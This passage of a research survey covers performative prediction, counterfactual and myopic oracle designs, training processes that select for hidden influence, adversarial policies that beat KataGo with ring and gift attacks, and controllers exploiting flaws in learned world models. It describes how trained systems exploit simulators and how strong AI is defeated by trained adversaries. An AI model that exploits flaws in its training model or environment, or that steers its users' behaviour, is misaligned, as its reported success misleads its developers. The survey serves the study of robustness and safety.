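*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that even when the conditions hold, retraining would need infinitely many rounds to reach the stable point exactly, so developers stop once the updates are small enough. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that also using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In the traffic example, using the average of the last two days' times as the forecast brings it to 30 minutes even if each extra minute deters four drivers.

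Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if ε is small enough, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can also be the worst one available. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and using the model makes z equal to 0.75θ. For a fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, and θ converges to zero. But the resulting loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

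### Whether ignoring influence makes a system safer

A searcher that leaves out its own influence doesn't plan to use it. The route planner will never cause a jam on purpose, and a forecaster that treats the coin as fixed has no reason to exaggerate. Some designs for safe AI are meant to produce this kind of ignorance. A myopic question-answerer, for example, is trained to do well only on the present question, so it gains nothing by giving an answer that would make later questions easier.

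A counterfactual oracle is scored only on the occasional answers that its designers hide from everyone. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. This removes the reward for self-fulfilling prophecies, such as publicly predicting that a share price will rise and thereby pushing it up.

The design has a drawback if people act on the answers. Suppose 50 drivers take road A when there is no forecast, so the journey takes 35 minutes, and the oracle forecasts 35. If each extra minute puts off two drivers, publishing the forecast leaves about 23 on the road, and they take 27 minutes. The forecast is correct for a day when no forecast is published, but wrong on every day that drivers see it.

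Unplanned influence can also do serious harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a case in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital used the prediction to give them less care, it would remove the treatment that had kept their risk low. Some influence is welcome, however, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash.

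### How training can select for influence that the model leaves out

Krueger and colleagues also point out that even if a learner ignores its own influence, an outer training process that compares learners may favour those whose influence happens to help them. They tested this with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.

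In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero if the learner ignored its own influence. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error, but lowers the total error over both steps whenever the other number's variance is greater than 0.25. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did this, because each update was based only on the present error. Learners trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

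A second test used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each learner played against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. The learners were set to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected. They did under ordinary training, but population-based training often produced cooperators, especially with large populations and frequent replacement.

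Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why learners might cooperate. The outer process may evaluate learners over several turns, long enough for cooperation to increase their total reward. It may also favor cooperation because of a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is therefore in a better position. The second mechanism doesn't require an outer process. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward for each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Most of its defections followed defections and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, so cooperation looked at least as good as defection.

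A remedy called "context swapping" moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefited from each one's influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only if their accuracy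 was above 60%. This suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect.

The simulation had these feedback effects built in, so it can't show how large they are on real news sites. But it shows that selection can favour influence even when the selected model does no search. Each recommender was a one-layer network that predicted which article the user would click. The network contained no plan to change the audience, because the process that favoured such changes was outside it.

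## Adversarial experiments on superhuman Go programs

A Go program's search uses the exact rules of the game, so it makes no errors from a wrong model of the game, and the best programs play far better than any human. Yet researchers have trained weak opponents that regularly beat them. The programs lose because their evaluation function misjudges a kind of position that amateur players handle easily, and searching longer only partly makes up for it.

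In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. The network's two main outputs are a policy, which assigns a probability to each move, and a value, the estimated chance of winning.

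KataGo is about as good as a weak professional when it plays the moves its policy suggests, without any search. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans with more than about 128 search visits per move.

### How the adversary trains

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

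The adversary also uses a modified tree search. When a program trains by self-play, its search can model the opponent as a copy of itself, but here the opponent is KataGo. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the adversary's search therefore runs KataGo's own network on the position and picks a move at random according to the network's move probabilities. This concentrates the search on the moves KataGo is likely to play, including its mistakes.

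This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo when it searches. A second version, which needs more compute, runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. Wang and colleagues tried it on five winning positions in which the first version had chosen a losing move against KataGo at a million visits per move. It found the right move in all five, although one required 100,000 simulated visits at each of KataGo's turns. The main experiments used the first version, with 600 visits per move.

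A randomly initialized network would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn little. The adversary therefore started training against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

### An attack that search defeats

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but these experiments used rules that score the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo dominated. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too. KataGo lost the points for that area because the adversary's stones were still in it.

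This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247. After its final move, it always rated its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

Some people suggested that KataGo was following human customs and had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its optional features for human-style play and that it had trained under the scoring rules used in these games.

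The attack stopped working once KataGo used a small amount of search, 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary then lost every game. But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness that search did not remove.

### The ring attack

The second adversary wins by capturing a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. An expert Go player on the team studied the adversary's games and describes the method in three steps.

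1. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. It surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures it, before KataGo does anything to save it.

KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few adjacent empty points and no good defense, but it tends to play elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

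| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the patch | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without the patch | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the patch | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. A result of 72% in 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Even so, the adversary clearly won more often than not against a program that would need over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

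This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to ordinary amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where its rating settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. The expert also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, lost to the expert even with 100,000 search visits per move.

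The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's moves even when it played other programs. It still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, ring attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The weakness is therefore common to many programs that learned Go in a similar way.

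Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside KataGo's network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and left it open in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar for both up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against ring attacks changed the same channels. This suggests that the network handles rings in those channels, but it doesn't explain why the network misjudges them.

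### How much more search helps

The adversary's win rate falls slowly as KataGo searches more. It drops from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million visits, which is about 2,400 times as much search.

A KataGo that searches more is harder for the adversary to predict and may form fewer rings, so part of this fall may not reflect better judgement. To separate these effects, the team's Go expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. The researchers then increased the search and checked whether KataGo ranked a winning move first.

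| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings. But these positions came from games against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final version trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were harder to find. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that this version had won against KataGo at a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

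The final version of the adversary set deeper traps than the early version. In 25 games won by the early version, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The difference apparently came from training against a stronger search.

These results make sense given how KataGo's search uses its network. The policy decides which moves get most of the visits, and the value scores the positions that the search reaches. If the network misjudges a ring in the current position, it will usually misjudge the same ring a few moves later, so most additional visits return the same mistaken estimate and averaging them doesn't correct it. The search gets reliable information only from lines that reach or nearly reach the capture. It rarely follows such lines by chance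 because they require several accurate moves in a row from the adversary, as do the short traps that mislead MCTS in chess. Here the network's misjudgment also directs the search away from them.

The adversary itself gained little from more search. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. Its advantage came from a strategy it had already learned, not from looking further ahead than KataGo.

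### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions it misjudged, by starting 0.08% of its self-play games with a ring attack already under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

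Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later networks. The December 2023 network had received a full year of this training. One new adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits by capturing rings. Another won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that the researchers called the gift attack.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture a stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the research. The adversary then uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

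KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack had stopped working and the ring-capturing adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Because it started from an earlier adversary, its additional training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

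### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. They trained KataGo against an adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. During the defence stages, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill.

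In every round of training, KataGo soon beat its current adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. However, it rarely reached 100%, even though an amateur could defeat its opponents' strategy.

The researchers then trained the adversary once more, against the final version of KataGo. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, took about a quarter as much computing power as training that version of KataGo.

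Every adversary in the series captured rings, but some built a large group inside the ring, some built a very small one, and some placed it differently. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others, since the answer is usually to capture the inside group. KataGo evidently didn't learn anything so general. Its training made it good at handling the rings it had encountered but not reliable against new ones.

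More rounds might eventually cover enough variations, but over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computing power. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The final program was still clearly superhuman, but it won only 34% of its games against the version it had started from.

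### A different kind of network

The programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Such a method is likely to fail on a ring, because whether the ring closes depends on stones that may be far apart.

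To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. They estimate that the program matched the best humans at 32,768 visits per move and was slightly stronger than them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

The new program had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program even misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where distance should matter less. As it trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go but easier for the original adversary to beat. The same happened with a small convolutional network trained for comparison.

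Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself seldom encounters strategies it would not choose, and if both sides misjudge rings, neither will exploit the other's mistake. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but these programs have not reached it. A much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues mention a separate project that combined the two types of network and found the result more robust against ring positions, but still vulnerable.

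### Search in the defended programs

The defences changed how much KataGo gained from searching longer. A moderate increase in search stopped some adversaries almost completely, but others still won a large share of their games.

| Program and adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network, ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
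| May 2024 network, large-ring attack | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, first new adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds, second new adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The two new adversaries in the last rows had trained only against the final program. Both captured rings, but their attacks worked only when KataGo searched relatively little. The adversaries used 600 visits themselves, so Tseng and colleagues reduced their search to test whether they were beating KataGo at 512 visits only because they searched more. With no search, these two and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of their games.

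A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some attacks delay the disaster until the network no longer detects it, so the search needs a very large number of visits to find it. The results for the last two adversaries fit this explanation, since eight times as much search nearly stopped them. The adversaries in the first three rows withstood added search better, even though KataGo searched 16 times as much in the right-hand column.

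Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search helped KataGo against a copy of itself whose search was fixed. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, although the copy was a far better Go player. Extra search therefore helps less against this weakness than against ordinary strong play.

### KataGo since May 2024

The published win rates apply to particular networks and don't show how often the current KataGo would lose. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the stronger, larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. The developers' earlier additions to the training data had greatly weakened each known attack within months, so the old adversaries are a poor guide to how vulnerable later versions are.

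KataGo is still used as a strong opponent. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, used version 1.18.2 with a network of the same 18-block design as those of December 2023 and May 2024. In its Go task, agents must win from favourable positions within eight moves, so it doesn't measure how well KataGo resists ring attacks. The record up to 2024 gives reason to doubt that the current networks could withstand a newly trained adversary, because success against the old attacks never carried over to the next one.

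### Whether a trained opponent is a fair test

One could object that this test is unreasonably harsh. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit and played about a million training games against an opponent that never changed. No human champion has faced anything similar. Go is also too complex for perfect play, so every program must have some weakness that a thorough enough search would find. In ordinary play, the programs are very reliable. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo is stronger. People had used KataGo for years before anyone is known to have exploited its trouble with rings.

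The objection holds for ordinary play, and the weakness hardly matters to a player who wants a strong practice partner. If one opponent in 10,000 used the ring attack and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by about 0.01 percentage points.

The search for a weakness was harsh, but once the adversary had found the attack, a person could learn it from game records and use it against programs whose networks they had never examined. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a human of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test because the defence is easy enough that an amateur could save the ring almost every time. Losing to a stronger player would not be the same kind of failure, because an amateur who took over would lose too.

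KataGo therefore wins robustly against opponents whose play roughly resembles the play in its training games, but not against every opponent the rules allow. Because the opponent is part of a Go program's surroundings, KataGo fails to produce a robust outcome even within the closed domain of the game. A high win rate and a deep search are also weak evidence of how the program will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

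The most artificial part of the test is that KataGo's network is frozen. A person who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for the trick in the next game, but KataGo's network does not change, however often it loses, until its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while its attackers are still learning. Such a program might be much harder to exploit, but the improvement would come from learning from its losses rather than from a longer search.

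## Experiments on planners that use learned models

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, but nobody can write down exact rules for how a cup behaves in a robot's hand. An agent planning in such a setting can learn a world model instead. It acts, records the result of each action, and trains a neural network to predict these results. It can then use the network's predictions to test actions, which is safer and uses fewer resources than trying them in reality.

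Some agents run this search before each action. Other systems search only during training, for a policy that scores well in the learned model, and the finished policy then acts without searching. Either way, the optimizer's curse and accumulating prediction errors can mislead the search. Experiments since 2018 have measured how much harm these problems do and what reduces it.

### A policy that worked only in the learned game

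In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of more than 750 counts as solving the task. They built and tested their agent in four steps.

1. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random.
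2. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
3. They searched for the weights of a very small controller that would survive as long as possible in the predicted game. The search tried many sets of weights and based new ones on the best so far.
4. They ran the finished controller in the real game.

In early attempts, the search found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made flaws in the model easier to exploit.

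To fix this, they made the learned game more random. The network predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the simulation departs from the most likely one.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
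| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that acts at random averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were no better than random there, despite nearly perfect scores in the learned game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the low real score at that setting is due more to the danger missing from the model than to the search finding loopholes. At higher temperatures, fireballs behave less predictably, and a trick that works once may fail the next time. The controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the learned one, but only tests in the real game could show that 1.15 was the best setting.

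The finished controller multiplied its inputs by fixed weights and ran no search, so it was not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The search that exploited the model took place during training.

### Short predictions from real states

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model once, on random play, and then relied on it for whole games. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, relied on their model much less. They started many short predictions from states the agent had visited in the real environment, used the results as extra training data for a policy, and kept retraining the model as the policy collected new experience. The model was an ensemble of networks, and a randomly chosen network predicted each step.

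The experiments used simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method needed 300,000 steps in the simulator to match the performance that the same learning algorithm reached after 3 million steps without a learned model.

One experiment on Hopper, a one-legged robot, varied the length of the predictions. The best schedule increased it from one step to 15 during training, but predicting a single step ahead kept much of the benefit. 200-step predictions were still fairly accurate, yet they produced worse policies than shorter predictions did, and 500-step predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

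Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy was exploiting the model. On Hopper, the policy's rewards in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real reward, whereas it would have overestimated it if the policy had been exploiting the model.

Taken literally, the first worst-case bound in "When to Trust Your Model" implied that the model should not be used at all, because the bound assumed that accuracy would fall quickly as the policy changed. The paper then measured this and found that models trained on more data stayed accurate for policies further from the one that had collected the data. With the measured rate in the bound, short predictions became worthwhile as long as the model's error was low enough.

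### How much search contributes to MuZero

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game it is playing. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), runs a similar Monte Carlo tree search inside a learned model. The model predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the value of the resulting state and the probabilities of the next actions. It doesn't predict what the next image or board will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi and set a new state of the art on Atari video games.

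MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to calculate the targets its network learns from, and to choose actions after training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and simulated robots. It scaled each version's score so that 0% matched an untrained network and 100% matched the full MuZero.

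| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Calculating learning targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came through training. Once the network had learned from the searches, it could act nearly as well without them in most tasks, though not in Go or Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Agents still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when the training searches looked no more than two steps ahead.

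More search sometimes made a trained agent worse. Most of the agents had trained with at most 50 simulated continuations per action. With 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below normal. This test did not include Go, where the original MuZero work had found that more search helped.

Errors in the learned model explain only part of this. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator, searching 25 to 625 continuations raised the median score by only about two points. They tested agents on unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. With the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 continuations and then fell sharply, while with the real simulator they didn't fall until 3,125.

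The remaining errors came from the agent's estimates of value. MuZero's search concentrates on actions that its policy favours. Replacing it with a breadth-first search, which tries every action equally, made performance collapse even with the real simulator. The value network had learned mainly from actions the policy favoured, so its estimates for other actions were less reliable, and a search that considered every action was likely to choose one whose value the network overestimated.

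### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's learned model more directly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then ran the same actions in the learned model and in the real environment, starting from states the agents had reached, and compared the total rewards.

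For the agents' usual behaviour, the model was very accurate over short horizons and less accurate over longer ones. Another test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in the cart task and of four in the other two tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that an agent was less likely to choose.

This limits how much an agent can improve by planning. A better policy may require actions that the present policy rarely takes, and the model predicts the results of those actions least accurately. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later. Deeper search in such a model may not find the better policy, because that policy doesn't score higher in the model.

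He and colleagues then let the agents plan with and without suggestions from their policies. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network and estimated values by playing random actions inside the model. Without suggestions, search in the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the cart task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. With suggestions, search in the learned model did somewhat better than the policy alone in the cart and spacecraft tasks, but no better in Breakout.

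The policy's suggestions, usually seen as a way to save time, also kept the search among actions that the model could predict. The complete MuZero, with its value network, did substantially better with search than without it in all three tasks, so the experiment shows a weakness in the model rather than in MuZero as a whole. The experiment covered only environments without randomness.

### When search hurts despite an accurate model

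*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a better model won't always fix the problem. It compares two programs for controlling simulated robots. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead in a learned model and uses a value function to estimate what follows. MR.Q also learns a model, but uses it only to help its network represent states and actions, and its policy acts without search.

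One experiment added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. In a task where a two-legged robot learns to run, the two programs' predictions of a plan's value had almost the same average error, 12.5 and 12.2 points. Yet adding search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points, while TD-MPC2 scored 158 points higher with search than without it.

The difference came from how the programs learn values. When search chooses the actions, the program collects data about those actions. But it trains its value function as if its policy network will choose the next action, and that network may choose actions that the program has hardly tried. The value function tends to overestimate these actions, and search then favours them. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every environment where Chang and colleagues checked for it. Ant had the least overestimation and was the only one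 of these environments where search helped.

As a remedy, they made the value estimates pessimistic by training ten value functions and using the lowest estimate in both learning and search. The table gives average scores on four sets of tasks, each with its own scale.

| Tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | With search and the lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
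| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The version in the last column included a few smaller changes, but the extra value functions had the largest effect on Gym, where going back to two lowered the score by 0.63. On the DeepMind tasks, the program still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search.

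Chang and colleagues also describe a case where search fails even with a perfect model and perfect values. An agent has ten actions at each step, and only one keeps a distant reward within reach. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of finding the right one. With 1,000 sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in 10 million. An agent that always took the action with the highest value would succeed every time.

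### Exact search in machine translation

In these experiments, it can be hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the model, the value estimates or the search. Machine translation is a cleaner test. A translation network gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. A program then searches for the most probable translation.

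Neural translation systems usually look for the most probable translation with beam search, which builds translations one word at a time and keeps only the best few, often ten, at each step. It can miss the most probable translation because it discards nearly all the candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search that always finds it. Since adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, their program could safely drop any partial translation that was less probable than a complete one it had already found.

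Both methods used the same network to translate the same 2,169 English sentences into German. The translations were scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word only | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

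For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Suppose, for example, that the network gives every correct word a probability of 0.7 and the empty translation a probability of 0.001. A correct translation of ten words then has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, which is higher than that of the empty translation, but a correct translation of 20 words has a probability of about 0.0008, which is lower. In the experiment, the empty translation was the most probable one for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words). Beam search avoids this result by dropping the empty translation at the first step if ten opening words are more probable.

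The network was the same throughout and exact search made no mistakes, so the fall from 30.3 to 2.1 must come from the objective. A translation's probability is a useful guide to its quality among the candidates that a weak search considers, but a thorough search finds poor translations that have high probability.

Forbidding empty translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many were only a little longer than that. In a further test on roughly half of the sentences, exact search matched or slightly beat beam search once something else fixed the length. It scored 37.0, the same as beam search, when its translations had to be as long as beam search's, and 37.9 when they had to be as long as the human translations.

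Larger language models had the same flaw. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that the basic version of LLaMA, a model from Meta, assigned the highest probability to an empty response for 70.7% of prompts. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable response from versions trained to follow instructions was usually good when it wasn't empty.

### Robot world models in 2025 and 2026

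The world models that roboticists now use are far larger than the one Ha and Schmidhuber trained on Doom. Many generate video of what a robot's cameras would see if it carried out a given series of movements. They can be good at predicting which control policies will work. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real trials of each policy with 50 simulated ones and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 for another model and a 38% improvement in a robot policy's success rate without further real-world practice.

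Predicted and actual success rates can be highly correlated and still far apart. If a model predicted success rates of 70%, 80% and 90% for policies that actually succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, the correlation would be perfect. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model can compare two actions from the same starting point, which a planner needs to do.

Videos that look right can also show impossible events. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether the actions in a predicted video work when a robot carries them out. In one video, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, and the object rises anyway. *WoW* (2025) reports that replaying videos as robot movements succeeded 94.5% of the time on easy tasks, 75.2% on medium ones and 17.5% on hard ones. In tests of the system's own plans on a physical robot, the best version scored 0.64, and versions without additional training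 for the task did much worse.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether published models could distinguish success from failure. They altered some of the movements in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On LIBERO-Goal, one set of simulated tasks, this gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes.

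The published model gave values above 0.5 to 79% of the failures but only about 70% of the successes, although higher values should mean success. A randomly chosen success had a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet the same model controlled the robot successfully in 98.4% of trials on these tasks. Its usual actions were good, but a planner could not have used its predictions to identify which unusual actions to avoid.

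Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on altered demonstrations, including ones that failed. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, and the chance of ranking a random pair correctly rose to 74%. When they repeated the training, the share of failures above 0.5 averaged 38% over four models. In two tests on a real robot arm moving a cup, a video model trained further only on successes predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. With the altered demonstrations, this fell to 10 of 30.

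The repair had drawbacks. On LIBERO-Goal, the model gave 38% of successful sequences a value of 0.5 or less, up from about 31%. In another simulator, training on altered grasps made the model more sensitive to changes in the robot's actions, but at one stage the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before. A low rate of false optimism can be misleading by itself. On a set of longer tasks, only 2.5% of failures had a value above 0.5, but fewer than 1% of successes did.

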